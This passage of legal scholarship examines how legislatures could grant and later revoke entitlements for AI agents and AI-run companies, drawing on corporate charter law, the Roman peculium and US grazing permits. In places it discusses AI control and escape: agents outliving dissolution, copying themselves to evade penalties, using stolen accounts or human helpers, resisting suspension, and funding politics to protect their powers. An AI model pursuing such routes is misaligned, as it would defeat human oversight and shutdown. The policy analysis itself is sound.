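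The 1972 law already covers companies whose purpose is illegal. A court-appointed liquidator sells the assets, pays the debts and any damages, and gives whatever is left to the state for public education. If the purpose was legal but the company's activities were not, owners who can prove they acted in good faith keep their share. The law is unusually clear about who gets the money, but these rules apply only to wrongdoing, so they would not justify confiscating assets from an automated company that had obeyed the law.

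The bill has moved slowly. In August, Ybarra reported in La Nación that the governing party had restarted the committee debate after a pause (*Senado*, 2026). Specialists then disagreed about the bill at a committee hearing, according to La Prensa (*El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*, 2026).

On 20 August, El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported a retreat. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, said that each automated company would need a responsible person, either a human being or another legal entity, who was competent to control the automated systems. The change would rule out companies with no responsible party, although that party could itself be a company. The bill was then still in the Senate's General Legislation Committee. A separate lower-house bill, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción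 Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies and includes human responsibility in its title.

The government could narrow its proposal with almost no difficulty because no automated companies existed yet. If Congress had passed the original text and a thousand such companies had opened bank accounts, the same change would have needed a transition period and a rule for companies that could not find anyone willing to take responsibility.

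### What state bans on AI personhood would stop

At least four American states now ban AI personhood, but these bans probably would not stop an A-corp. North Dakota's law excludes AI from its definition of a person, and Utah's forbids government bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood. But a company with human owners is already a legal person in both states, whatever software its managers use.

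The bans also have limited reach. States normally recognise companies from other states, so an AI-run company from Delaware could do business in Utah unless Utah passed a law against it. The Supreme Court accepted in *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839) that a state may refuse to recognise an outside company, but its later Commerce Clause decisions prevent states from shutting out companies engaged in interstate trade. To keep AI-run companies out, a state would need rules on who may manage a company, and a ban on AI personhood does not set them.

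### Whether the state can dissolve a company at will

The best-known objection to AI rights is that they would stop people from turning off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026) report in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that four prominent figures have recently raised it: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, and the physicist Max Tegmark. Harari, responding to Argentina's bill, warned that company personhood would give AI a master key to the financial, economic and political systems.

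Alexander and Simon, a legal scholar and a philosopher, think this worry is misplaced for companies because a state can dissolve the companies it creates. They think a real conflict of rights arises only if the law recognises an AI as a natural person.

Legislatures have much more freedom than officials to take back a corporate charter, as the cases below show. A state's business registry can usually dissolve a company for failing to file reports or pay fees, but the company can often fix the fault and be reinstated. For anything more serious, an attorney general normally has to convince a court that the company committed fraud or badly abused its powers. In 2020 New York's attorney general asked a court to dissolve the National Rifle Association because its leaders had allegedly misused its money. The judge rejected that request in 2022, finding that the alleged conduct had mainly harmed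 the association and its members rather than the public.

A more basic difficulty is that dissolving a company does not switch off the AI that runs it. The model still exists on somebody's servers and could be managing another company the next day. *How to Count AIs* offers a partial answer. An agent outside the A-corp system could not own money or make enforceable contracts, and sellers of computing power would prefer customers they could sue. The paper compares such an agent to a person without a bank account. This answer depends on strict enforcement, because people without bank accounts do manage to buy things, and an agent could do the same with a stolen account or a cooperative human.

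Officials who fear a particular AI therefore need power over its servers and its weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. Property rights would do little to stop them. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia order the felling of ornamental cedars that carried a disease dangerous to nearby apple orchards, without paying the owners. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), it let the city seize, without a prior hearing, poultry that inspectors considered spoiled, because the owner could sue afterwards if they were wrong. A court would probably treat a dangerous computer program similarly if officials could show that the danger was real.

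### AIs recognised as natural persons

Alexander and Simon then consider the harder case, in which the law treats an AI as a natural person. They do not think current systems qualify, and they do not argue for building any that would. Their criteria include reasoning, autonomy, a persistent identity, a firm disposition to act morally, the ability to keep promises and possibly sentience. A system that nobody could align would probably fail these criteria, so the law would leave people free to switch it off.

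They suppose that an AI person would have a right to continued existence, comparable to the human right to life, that would protect it against permanent deletion and against having its identity broken up. A pause that preserves the AI's weights and current state doesn't violate this right, because the AI can resume where it stopped. The pause restricts only the AI's liberty, and the law already lets governments restrict human liberty to protect the public, as in quarantine and involuntary psychiatric commitment. A paused AI would lose less than a quarantined person, who ages and has to live through the confinement.

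Under one proposal, a specialised AI without rights of its own would watch for signs of danger and could suspend an AI person immediately. A board of humans and AIs would then review the case, and an agent the suspended AI had chosen in advance would argue on its behalf. The government would have to justify each renewal of the suspension. It might also have to fund research into making the system safe, since a suspension that never ends amounts to deletion. If an AI person had already done serious harm, there would be a trial with a higher burden of proof, and the punishment could be permanent deletion.

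This reply to the four critics is fairly persuasive on the law. American courts have upheld quarantine powers since *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), a case about compulsory vaccination. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997) the Supreme Court let a state confine a sex offender after his prison sentence because of what he might do next. Alexander and Simon admit that acting on predictions would be the most controversial part of their scheme. They also argue that a credible promise of reversible suspension would make an AI less inclined to resist, because it would lose less by giving in. In the game from the previous section, the promise raises the AI's payoff after withdrawal.

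The critics' worry is more convincing as a point about speed and politics. An AI person with money could hire good lawyers, challenge every renewal and ask judges to block the scheme before it was used. The outline also depends on a monitoring AI spotting danger early enough, and court procedures cannot make up for its failure to do so.

Recognition as a natural person has a further drawback for a staged grant. According to Alexander and Simon, a later legislature could suspend an AI person but could not cancel its status. A suspended AI would presumably also keep its property, as prisoners do, and somebody would have to manage it. If the AI had $5 million, the government could stop it from acting for years but would have no claim to the money.

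### Charters as contracts, and the reserved power

*Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819) limited a state's power over the corporations it charters. King George III had chartered the college in 1769 under a board of twelve trustees, who chose their own successors. In 1816 New Hampshire's legislature renamed it a university, enlarged the board to 21 and added a board of overseers. The old trustees sued. Chief Justice Marshall held that the charter was a contract, that the state had taken over the king's obligations under it, and that the Contract Clause forbade the state to rewrite it without the trustees' consent.

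On that view, a company charter is close to a vested right. Justice Story, who agreed with the result, wrote in a separate opinion that a legislature that wants the power to change a charter has to reserve it when granting the charter.

States acted on the suggestion. From 1831, Massachusetts law let the legislature amend or repeal every new charter at will, and similar clauses became standard in state statutes and constitutions. Delaware's corporation law still uses almost the same words, although it preserves liabilities that companies and their officers have already incurred. These clauses are the reason Alexander and Simon can treat dissolution as a matter of discretion. A state that left such a clause out of an AI statute would have to argue about whether the statute was a contract, a dispute that one more sentence in the statute would have avoided.

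Legislatures have seldom used the power to abolish whole classes of company. Delaware, for example, raises a large share of its revenue from company fees and taxes, so it has good reason not to drive companies away.

Even when a state has not reserved the power to change a charter, courts have been reluctant to find implied rights in it. In 1785 Massachusetts chartered a company to build a toll bridge between Boston and Charlestown. In 1828 it chartered a second bridge close by, which was to become free once its builders had recovered their costs. The old bridge lost its business, and its owners claimed that their charter implied a promise not to authorise such a competitor. In *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge* (1837), Chief Justice Taney rejected the claim, holding that courts should read public grants narrowly and that the state kept any power it had not clearly given up. He added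 that a different rule would let old turnpike companies block the railways.

A state could use this approach to reduce the value of AI entitlements without withdrawing them. Suppose registered AI agents have earned well because they were the only AIs allowed to contract. The state could open the same market to a rival kind of company, and the agents would have no claim for their lost profits unless the statute had expressly promised them exclusivity.

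*Stone v. Mississippi* (1880) went further. In 1867 Mississippi sold a lottery company a 25-year charter, but soon afterwards it adopted a constitution banning lotteries. Chief Justice Waite wrote that a lottery charter is in effect only a licence, which the people may end whenever the public good requires, even if the holder has paid for it.

It is uncertain how far the reasoning in *Stone* would reach. It would apply more readily to a ban on AI agents that had begun to defraud pensioners than to a ban on AIs that had done nothing wrong but owned more than the legislature liked. Courts now ask whether a law that substantially impairs contracts serves a significant public purpose by reasonable means, and states often pass that test. A state with a reserved power would rarely need to rely on *Stone*.

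### What remains after a company ends

Under English common law, a dissolved company's land once went back to whoever had granted it, its goods went to the Crown, and debts owed to it or by it were cancelled. If that were still the rule, dissolving an AI-run company would leave nothing for its shareholders or creditors. American courts abandoned the rule in the nineteenth century. In *Bacon v. Robertson* (1855), after a Mississippi bank had forfeited its charter, the Supreme Court held that the surplus left after paying its debts belonged to the shareholders.

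*Greenwood v. Freight Co.* (1882) applied the same reasoning to a deliberate repeal. In 1872 Massachusetts chartered a new freight railway in Boston, let it take over an older company's tracks if it paid compensation, and repealed the older company's charter. A shareholder sued. Justice Miller held that the 1831 clause allowed the repeal, and that the company could no longer run trains or do anything else that depended on its charter. But the property and contract claims it had already acquired survived, and the courts would protect them if the legislature provided no way to do so.

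Miller limited this to rights that do not by their nature depend on the charter. If the model scheme's stage 2 agent were a company, its bank balance, servers and claim against a customer would survive repeal, but its registration and digital key would not. A five-year contract to manage a warehouse would fall somewhere in between, because an abolished company could not perform it and it would be unclear who owed the warehouse owner damages.

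A state could not avoid the problem by amending the charter instead of repealing it. In the *Sinking Fund Cases* (1879), the Court let Congress use its reserved power to make two railway companies set money aside for their debts to the government and other lenders, because the money still belonged to the railways. But the Court said that a legislature cannot use a reserved power to take away property a company has already acquired. The same limit would apply to a state that moved an AI company from stage 3 back to stage 2. The state could forbid the company to acquire anything more and perhaps make it sell assets above the cap, but the proceeds would belong to the company or its owners.

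The usual rule that a dissolved corporation's surplus goes to its shareholders applies only if it has shareholders. In 1887 Congress dissolved the corporation of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, whose members then practised polygamy, and the government moved to take most of its property. The Supreme Court upheld this in *Late Corporation of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints v. United States* (1890). The majority held that the government could direct the property to other charitable uses because a charity has no shareholders entitled to a surplus. Three justices dissented and regarded the seizure as confiscation. Congress returned the property in stages between 1893 and 1896, after the Church renounced polygamy.

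An AI that owned property on its own would be in a position closer to the Church's than to the freight railway's. If a legislature ended its capacity to own anything, there would be no shareholders to claim the surplus, and the state could argue that property without an owner passes to the state. Property held under the most ambitious form of AI ownership may therefore be the easiest to confiscate. The Church precedent is weak, though, because it rested on Congress's special authority over a territory and on the law of charities. A modern court might also decide that the AI still existed and still owned the property. Creditors would come first in any case, although a holder that is not a person would raise problems for them that were familiar in Roman law.

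Ending a company also takes time. Delaware keeps a dissolved corporation in existence for at least three years so that it can finish lawsuits, sell its property, pay its debts and distribute the rest. An ordinary company's managers usually do this work. In an A-corp, the managers would be the AI agents whose conduct may have prompted the dissolution, and they would still control the bank account. A statute for AI-run companies should therefore put a human receiver in charge as soon as the state revokes the key.

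### Taking back one power at a time

Dissolution takes away all of a company's powers, and a state might prefer to remove only one. In 2025, campaigners in Montana set out to remove companies' power to spend money on politics. The state had banned such spending in 1912, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban in *American Tradition Partnership v. Bullock* (2012), following its ruling in *Citizens United* two years earlier that companies have a First Amendment right to spend money on elections.

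The new proposal would withdraw the powers Montana has given to corporations and grant them back without the power to spend money on elections, instead of banning that spending directly. Out-of-state companies would have the same restricted powers inside Montana. The campaigners can quote Marshall's *Dartmouth College* opinion, which described a corporation as having only the properties its charter gives it. They argue that if a company has no power to spend on politics, there is no such spending for the First Amendment to protect.

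In January 2026 the Montana Supreme Court kept the first version off the ballot because it combined constitutional changes that voters were entitled to vote on separately. The decision concerned the procedure for amending Montana's constitution and did not settle how far the reserved power goes. The sponsors then turned to a version written as an ordinary statute, and Hawaii legislators took up a bill that works similarly.

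*Citizens United* is a serious obstacle to both new measures. The majority wrote that a state cannot require corporations to give up First Amendment rights in exchange for the advantages it grants them, and a judge could easily conclude that the measures do this. If courts take that view, a state could still abolish a company, but it could not take away the company's right to political speech while letting it stay in business.

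AI entitlements would mostly be easier to cut back than this. Making contracts and holding property are economic powers, and since the late 1930s federal courts have upheld almost any economic regulation with a plausible purpose. Political spending is different because AI-run companies could use it to support candidates who promised never to repeal their other powers. A cautious legislature would want to withhold that power from stage 1 onwards. But *Citizens United* protects corporate speech regardless of a charter's terms, so a clause banning political spending might fail even in a company's first charter.

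## The Roman peculium, a revocable fund held by slaves

Many traders in ancient Rome were slaves, who were property and owned nothing. A master could let a slave trade with a fund called the peculium, which the master still owned and could take back at will. Even so, some slaves saved in it for years and bought their freedom. Lawyers have used the peculium as a model for software agents since at least 2008, because a software agent is also property that makes bargains for its owner.

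### A fund that belonged to the master

A Roman slave could not own anything or, with a few exceptions, go to court. Under the early rules, the master benefited from a slave's contracts but was not bound by them, so suppliers had little reason to deal with slaves. Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, trace how this became a serious problem after the second century BC, when conquest brought many more slaves into Roman households and masters left whole businesses to them. The praetor, the magistrate responsible for litigation, gradually introduced six remedies against the master. Three imposed unlimited liability and applied when, for example, the master had ordered a particular deal or had appointed the slave to manage a shop or a ship. The claim on the peculium, the *actio de peculio*, also covered deals the master knew nothing about,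 but the creditor could recover no more than the fund was worth.

Most of the surviving rules are in Book 15 of the Digest, a collection of jurists' opinions that the emperor Justinian issued in AD 533. One of them defines the peculium as what a slave keeps, with the master's permission, apart from the master's accounts, less anything the slave owes the master (*The Digest or Pandects*, translated by Scott, 1932). It could include land, money, debts that customers owed, and other slaves, who might have funds of their own.

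According to the jurist Paul, a master had to hand something over to add it to a slave's peculium, but to take it out he only had to show that he no longer wanted the slave to have it. The slave had no legal remedy and no claim to compensation.

### What a creditor could recover

Suppose a slave called Stichus runs a cloth shop with a fund of 100 aurei (gold coins). He owes a wool merchant 80 and his master 60. When the master hears that the merchant is about to sue, he moves 20 aurei from the fund into his own strongbox.

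The merchant could sue the master even if the master had forbidden the deal. The jurist Paul concluded that a shop sign telling customers not to do business with a slave named Januarius protected the master from unlimited liability for a shop manager, but not from the claim on the fund. The debt had to concern the fund's business, so a slave who guaranteed a friend's loan as a favour did not bind his master.

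The judge valued the fund on the date of judgment, which meant that a creditor could sue even while it was empty. The calculation in this case would be:

| Step | Aurei |
|---|---|
| Fund on the date of judgment | 80 |
| Add what the master withdrew in bad faith | + 20 |
| Subtract what Stichus owes the master | − 60 |
| Most the merchant can recover | 40 |

If the judge had not added back the 20, the master could have kept it and still deducted his full 60, leaving the merchant only 20. A master also acted in bad faith if he gave the fund to someone else because he expected a lawsuit, or if he let the slave run it down at the creditors' expense. He did nothing wrong if he used the fund to pay another genuine creditor first.

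The master's deduction was the harshest part of the scheme for outsiders. Ulpian, the jurist who wrote much of Book 15, justified it by presuming that the master had been quicker than everyone else to collect. Masters could also deduct what the slave owed other members of the household and the value of anything the slave had stolen from them. The merchant in the example is still short of 40. He could sue again if the fund grew, but could not demand security in the meantime.

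If the master knew that the slave was trading with the fund's goods, creditors could use a different remedy, the *actio tributoria*, under which the master ranked equally with them. If the whole 100 had been cloth, the merchant would have received about 57 aurei and the master about 43.

Creditors had much less protection if the master withdrew the fund honestly. If he had taken back all 100 aurei without meaning to avoid any creditor, the merchant would have had no claim on them. He could have sued only for any benefit his wool had brought the master beyond what Stichus already owed the master. Taking back the fund did not itself count as a benefit. In one of Ulpian's examples, a slave who owes his master 30 aurei borrows 40 and spends it on the master's other slaves, and the lender can recover 10.

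A son under his father's control could have a peculium too, but creditors could sue the son as well as the father. If the father withdrew the fund, they could still pursue the son for the whole debt. A slave could not owe a debt in civil law, so if a master honestly withdrew the fund, the creditor might have nobody to sue. The same could happen to people who dealt with an AI agent that could trade but could not be sued.

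Creditors could sue the master over the slave's fund without time limit while he kept the slave. After he sold or freed the slave, or the slave died, they had one year from the day they could first have sued. Within a year of a sale, they could sue either the seller or the new owner. Ulpian thought one year was enough because the fund ended with the sale or death. Delaware's three-year period for winding up a dissolved company serves a similar purpose.

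### How the fund became secure by custom

A master could lawfully take back a slave's peculium at any time. Koops (2020), in *The Practice of Manumission through Negotiated Conditions in Imperial Rome*, explains why many masters nevertheless left it alone and freed slaves who paid an agreed price. Slaves who could keep part of their takings worked harder and needed less supervision. When a master kept one bargain, his other slaves were more likely to trust theirs. The payment covered the cost of a replacement, and the master usually kept some claim on the freed slave's estate.

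Romans considered it wrong to break a promise to a slave, but a simple promise of freedom was unenforceable. In a reply from around AD 294, the emperor Diocletian confirmed that a mistress did not have to free a slave she had agreed to free. In another, he said that the provincial governor should at least urge a master who had already taken money for a slave's freedom to keep his word. American law sometimes protects an unwritten understanding, as in *Perry v. Sindermann*, but Roman slaves never gained a similar right to the peculium, however consistently masters respected it.

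Some masters may also have feared retaliation. In AD 61 a slave murdered Pedanius Secundus, the prefect of Rome. The historian Tacitus writes that one possible motive was that Pedanius had agreed a price for the man's freedom and then refused to free him.

Over time the emperors made some of these bargains enforceable, mostly against people other than the original master. A slave could arrange for a free person to buy him with money from the peculium and then free him. From the 160s, he could go to court if the buyer failed to free him. This is close to Nardo's proposal that AIs should rely on human go-betweens, except that the slave could eventually sue the go-between. Masters could also promise freedom in a will on payment of a fixed sum. The heirs could not back out, and if they stopped the slave from getting the money, he became free anyway. But the master could change the will at any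 time before he died, so the fund was least secure against the person who had granted it.

### How good the evidence is

Koops reports that about 190 passages of the Digest concern slaves who paid for their freedom, against 45 in which a master freed a slave without any condition. This suggests that payment was common, but the count probably exaggerates how common, because conditions caused disputes and jurists wrote about disputes. The evidence outside the legal texts is thinner, and few Roman inscriptions mention whether a freed slave paid. Papyri from Roman Egypt record prices, such as 2,200 silver drachmae in AD 221, and an inscription now in Leiden mourns a slave who died at 28 "when he ought to be manumitted at age 30". Koops accepts that most of this evidence concerns skilled or trusted slaves, and that little is known about the chances of freedom for those who worked in the fields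 and mines.

Two imperial replies state that a slave freed by a living master kept the fund unless the master took it away, while a slave freed by will lost it unless the will gave it to him. Roth (2010) argues in *Peculium, freedom, citizenship* that the first rule reflects a sale, in which the master took the agreed price and let the slave keep the rest. Keith Bradley, however, thought that many slaves needed the peculium for basic necessities, which would have left little for buying freedom. Silver (2016), in *At the base of Rome's peculium economy*, doubts that a fund was enough to motivate people enslaved by force, and argues that the system rested on people who had sold themselves into slavery by contract. If Silver is right, the most secure funds may have belonged to people who could negotiate terms while they were still free.

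The rule for living masters also shows how easily a revocable holding can become permanent. If the master freed a slave without mentioning the fund, the slave became its owner, but he could not sue the fund's debtors until the master assigned him the claims. A legislature that moved AI agents from revocable to permanent entitlements would need to specify which assets and contract claims they would keep.

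### The digital peculium

Andrew Katz, a technology lawyer, sketched a scheme for software agents in *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (Society for Computers and Law, 2008). Owners who registered an agent and set aside a fund for it would be liable only up to the amount of the fund, except in cases such as fraud or dangerous goods. Owners of unregistered agents would probably be liable for everything. The register would list the agent's owner, the size of the fund, and how much of it earlier deals might still use up. If an agent had a £10,000 fund and £7,000 in open commitments, a new customer would know that only £3,000 was free. A bank or insurer would guarantee the fund, at first against a full deposit and later, once it understood the risks, for an annual fee.

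Katz also wondered what stopped a Roman master from reclaiming the fund between the start of a lawsuit and the judgment. The Digest's rule on bad faith addressed this, but it only helped a creditor who could show what the master had intended. Katz's own scheme works better, because a bank or insurer has promised to pay regardless of what the owner does.

The legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo calls such a fund a "digital peculium". Izumo (2018), in *Digital Specific Property of Robots*, presents it as an alternative to electronic personhood, which seemed premature for the robots of the time. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares it to an escrow account and suggests requiring AI agents to have registered capital or insurance to cover any damage they do. *Operational Agency* (2026), on tracing blame for what AI systems do, cites both the limited claim on the fund and the master's full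 liability for deals he had ordered. Heine and Quintavalla think lawyers have paid too much attention to the peculium and too little to the other five remedies. They would vary the owner's liability with the task, as the praetors did.

Pagallo also describes the peculium as a sort of "proto-limited liability company". Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci, in *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-Run Businesses*, similarly see it as an indirect way to limit liability. The legal rules support this, but Koops finds very little evidence outside the legal texts that Romans deliberately organised businesses this way. Most of these businesses were probably small.

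### Where the comparison fails

The digital peculium copies the Roman fund's protection for creditors but not its incentive for slaves. In Katz's scheme, the agent's income belongs to its owner, and the fund exists to reassure customers and limit the owner's losses. Katz could not see how to reproduce the incentive, since a computer program had no use for rewards or freedom. This objection is weaker for the future systems that Salib and Goldstein have in mind. But those systems would need some protection against their owners, which the peculium never gave slaves as a legal right.

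Roman custom is poor evidence for Salib and Goldstein's view that people keep promises to a weaker party when both sides gain from trade, because masters also ruled by terror. After the murder of Pedanius, the Senate debated whether to apply a law that required the execution of every slave living under the same roof. Slaves may have kept their side of the bargain because they feared such punishment, and no one can separate the effect of that fear from the effect of gains from trade.

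Another practical difference is that a slave could not duplicate himself. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* points out that an AI agent facing a penalty could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company start another one to escape its debts. A fund attached to a single registered agent would do little about the copies.

Cursi (2026), in *IA*, considers the comparison between an intelligent machine and a Roman slave inadequate, but she thinks the Roman concern to make whoever can best bear the cost pay for the harm is still useful. *From Slaves to Synths?* doubts that long-discarded laws of slavery are the best argument for creating a similar structure today. Koops concludes that the prospect of buying freedom made slavery more stable, because it gave slaves a reason to obey. If AI systems turn out to have interests, a fund on the Roman model might similarly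 help their owners control them. If they have none, an insured deposit would protect customers as well as such a fund.

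## Grazing permits on United States public land

Ranchers graze cattle and sheep on public land in the American West under permits that Congress made revocable in 1934. Custom has protected these permits better than the law has, much as it protected the Roman slave's fund. The government has seldom taken a permit back, and many have passed from one owner of a ranch to the next for generations.

### What Congress granted in 1934

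In the nineteenth century anybody could graze livestock on the open federal range. The Supreme Court called this an implied licence in *Buford v. Houtz* (1890), when it refused to let cattle ranchers keep sheep off a range where public plots lay between their own. In *Light v. United States* (1911), it held that the government had only tolerated the practice, had given nobody a vested right and could end the licence at any time.

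By the 1930s overgrazing had damaged much of the range, and Congress passed the Taylor Grazing Act of 1934. Section 3, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 43—Public Lands*, lets the Secretary of the Interior issue permits for up to ten years in return for an annual fee. Local landowners in the livestock business get preference over other applicants. Existing holders get preference at renewal, but renewal remains at the Secretary's discretion, and the Secretary decides how many animals may graze and when.

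Section 3 of the Taylor Grazing Act ends with a no-property clause, which provides that an entitlement is not a property right. Officials must safeguard grazing privileges, but a permit "shall not create any right, title, interest, or estate" in the land. Laws on radio licences, fishing quotas and pollution allowances have similar clauses.

But the same section also bars the Secretary from refusing renewal to a rancher who has obeyed the rules and pledged the ranch as security for a loan, if refusal would make the ranch worth less. Congress had therefore given banks a reason to expect that a permit would still be in force when the loan fell due, even though it had said that the permit was not property.

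Courts have read this promise narrowly. The policy scholar Leigh Raymond describes *LaRue v. Udall* (1963) in *Are grazing rights on public lands a form of private property*. A Nevada rancher had pledged his permit as security for a loan, and the government then transferred the land to a defence contractor. The court held that the promise protected him only against other ranchers who wanted the permit, and he received no compensation.

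The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) and the Forest Service run the federal grazing system. Ranchers can graze livestock on about 155 million of the BLM's 244 million acres and 93 million of the Forest Service's 193 million (Congressional Research Service, *Livestock Grazing on Lands Managed by the Bureau of Land Management*, 2026). Together the agencies administer roughly 23,000 permits and leases (Koshmrl, *Western stockgrowers cheer loosened grazing regs on public land*, 2026).

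The grazing fee for 2026 is $1.69 per animal unit month, which is the forage that a cow and her calf eat in a month. The formula that sets the fee has a floor of $1.35, which was the fee in 2025, and limits any yearly change to 25%, according to the Bureau of Land Management's *Livestock Grazing on Public Lands*. The latest rise was therefore the largest the formula allows, but ranchers still pay less than the $1.86 they paid in 1993.

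Permits usually run for ten years, and the agencies often renew them for several more terms. Ranchers can't legally sell a permit, and a BLM permit ends as soon as its holder sells the ranch. But the preference stays with the ranch, so the buyer can apply for a new permit and will probably get one.

### What the government owes for a permit

In *United States v. Fuller* (1973), the Supreme Court decided how much the no-property clause matters. The ranch covered about 44,800 acres of western Arizona. Its owners held title to only 1,280 acres, leased 12,027 from the state and grazed 31,461 under federal permits. The federal government condemned 920 of the acres they owned, mostly to make way for a dam and reservoir, and owed just compensation, which normally means the market price.

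A buyer would have paid more for those acres because of the public grazing around them, and the two sides disagreed about whether the jury could include that extra value. The government's expert valued the land at $136,500, while some of the ranchers' witnesses put it at nearly $1 million. The trial judge let the jury consider the permit land as long as it allowed for the chance that the government would withdraw the permits. The jury awarded $350,000.

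The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Rehnquist wrote that the government need not pay for value that it could have removed by revoking a permit on its own land. He did not want to push this principle to its logical conclusion. If a nearby post office made a plot more valuable, the government would still have to pay for the added value, because the public can use a post office, whereas the ranchers wanted payment for land from which they could keep the public out. Congress could choose to pay more than the Constitution requires.

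Justice Powell pointed out in dissent that the permits were still in force and that the reservoir would flood only a small part of the grazing land. He objected that the majority's rule depended only on what the government had the power to do with its land, not on what it had done or planned to do. He asked whether the government could also ignore location when valuing a petrol station beside a federal highway. He thought the ranch's extra value came from its location, since its owners would have been the obvious applicants for permits even if they had held none.

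Powell was probably right about what buyers would have paid. But under his approach, the more reliably officials renewed permits, the more the government would have to pay ranchers when it took their land. Under the majority's rule, renewing permits does not increase that compensation.

A state that bought out an AI-run company by compulsory purchase could try to use *Fuller* to pay only for the servers and the bank balance, and not for the extra that a buyer would pay for permission to trade. The argument is weaker than it was in *Fuller*, because Rehnquist relied on the government's ownership of the grass. In *Horne*, the raisin case, the Court refused to treat the freedom to sell one's own produce as a special benefit that the government could grant on conditions. Legal capacity for AIs would fall somewhere between these two cases, since it does not exist until a legislature creates it.

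The Nevada rancher Wayne Hage argued that a grazing permit merely recognised an older right, which settlers had earned by grazing the range first. He noted that ranch buyers pay for the grazing, that tax officials count it in a rancher's estate, and that the military compensates ranchers when it takes permit land. Raymond concludes that these facts show that a permit is valuable but do not make it a vested right. The federal appeals court for the western states rejected the Hage family's claim in *United States v. Estate of Hage* (2016), noting that none of the three main federal grazing statutes treats a permit as property.

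A permit protects its holder against unlawful government action. In *Red Canyon Sheep Co. v. Ickes* (1938), a court stopped officials from exchanging permit land without statutory authority, because the permit was valuable to its holder.

*Public Lands Council v. Babbitt* (2000) concerned a milder kind of withdrawal. Ranchers' associations challenged three changes that Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt made to the grazing rules in 1995. The first redefined "grazing preference", which had come to mean a claim to a certain amount of forage, as priority for a permit. The second let people outside the livestock business apply for permits. The third gave the government title to new permanent improvements, such as fences and wells, that ranchers built on public land.

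The Supreme Court unanimously upheld all three regulations. Justice Breyer reasoned that the Secretary's duty to safeguard grazing privileges applied only as far as it was consistent with the Act's other purposes, and that the Secretary had always had the power to reduce the number of animals. Sixty years of practice under the older definition had not created a right to keep it.

If the government wants the land for another public purpose, a 1976 provision in the U.S. Code's *Grazing leases and permits* requires it to give permit holders two years' notice before cancelling, except in an emergency. It must also pay for the holder's share of permanent improvements, but not for the forage.

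### Why permits last

Many grazing permits survive even though the law favours the government. In 2014 the law professor Bruce Huber offered an explanation that applies well beyond ranching. He found that private claims to federal land, including oil and coal leases, ski resorts, hydropower licences and cabins in national parks, tend to outlast both their terms and the policies that created them. Officials usually had the power to end these claims but chose to renew them, a process that makes an entitlement easier to extend than to withdraw.

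Grazing permits tend to last partly because renewal is the default. An official who renews a permit has little to explain, while one who refuses may face an appeal, a lawsuit and a call from a senator. Congress strengthened this default in 2014. If a permit expires before the agency has finished its environmental review, the agency must issue a new permit on the old terms until the review is done, so a staff shortage that delays the review helps the holder.

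The price of a ranch also includes the value of its permit. Suppose a permit saves a ranch $15,000 a year compared with renting private pasture. If buyers want a 5% return and expect renewal forever, they will pay $300,000 extra for the ranch. If they expected the permit to end after ten years, they would pay only about $116,000 extra, so the other $184,000 depends on renewals that the law does not promise.

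The rancher who first received the permit can collect that money by selling the ranch. The buyer has paid full price and makes only an ordinary return, so she loses heavily if officials decline to renew, although she never received a subsidy herself. If she borrowed to buy the ranch, her bank loses too. Alexandra Klass reports in *The Personhood Rationale and Its Impact on the Durability of Private Claims*, citing Huber, that banks routinely lend against permits because they know how reluctant the government is to end them. A generation after the grant, withdrawal therefore mostly hurts people who bought in good faith, as it later hurt owners of taxi medallions.

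Ranchers who hold permits are also organised. When Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt proposed in 1993 to raise the monthly grazing fee from $1.86 to $4.28 per animal unit, western senators fought the plan, and he left it out of the 1995 rules. Taxpayers each lost a few cents, too little for most to notice. Many ranchers don't want to own the land. A secure permit can suit them better, because they pay no property tax on the land and need not restore it after a drought.

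Enforcement is also expensive. A private owner often has neighbours who report trespassers, but much federal land has no neighbours except the permit holders. Land managers also want to avoid violence, and they let some violations go.

Huber chose his examples because they had lasted, so they cannot show how often private claims end quietly. Grazing on BLM land has roughly halved, from about 18 million animal unit months in 1954 to under 9 million in the mid-2010s. Drought, changes in ranching and government cuts played a part. The ratchet seems to have protected permits from abolition better than from reduction. That is encouraging for a staged grant, since a state might find it easier to lower the cap on AI contracts than to abolish them.

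The government can also end a permit when it is determined enough, but removing one oyster farm from the Point Reyes National Seashore in California took a fixed end date, organised environmental opponents and years of litigation. When the government was assembling the seashore in the 1970s, Congress let the farm keep operating there for forty years. A new owner bought it eight years before the permit ran out in 2012, knowing the date, but still lobbied and sued for an extension, with support from Senator Dianne Feinstein. The Interior Secretary refused to renew the permit, the owner lost in court, and the farm closed.

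### The Bundy dispute

Cliven Bundy's family had grazed cattle in southern Nevada since the 1870s. In 1993 the Bureau of Land Management limited grazing on about 600,000 acres near his ranch to protect the desert tortoise. Bundy ignored the limits and stopped paying fees, and the agency cancelled his permit. He left his cattle where they were, lost in court several times and ran up a bill of more than $1 million.

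The Bureau of Land Management waited until April 2014 to try to remove about 500 of Cliven Bundy's cattle from public land. Armed supporters gathered, television crews followed, and the officials left without the cattle. A judge dismissed the criminal charges against Bundy in 2018 because prosecutors had withheld evidence. His cattle were still on the land ten years after the standoff.

In 2016 his son Ammon helped lead an armed occupation of the Malheur National Wildlife Refuge in Oregon to protest against the imprisonment of Dwight and Steven Hammond, two ranchers convicted of setting fire to federal land. The occupation lasted 41 days, and police shot one of its leaders dead (Zellmer 2019, *Mitigating Malheur's Misfortune*). Jurors later acquitted Ammon Bundy and six others, although some occupiers pleaded guilty and prosecutors won convictions against four more. President Trump pardoned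 the Hammonds in 2018, and the BLM restored their grazing privileges despite their years of violations. The next administration rescinded a renewal of their permit in 2021.

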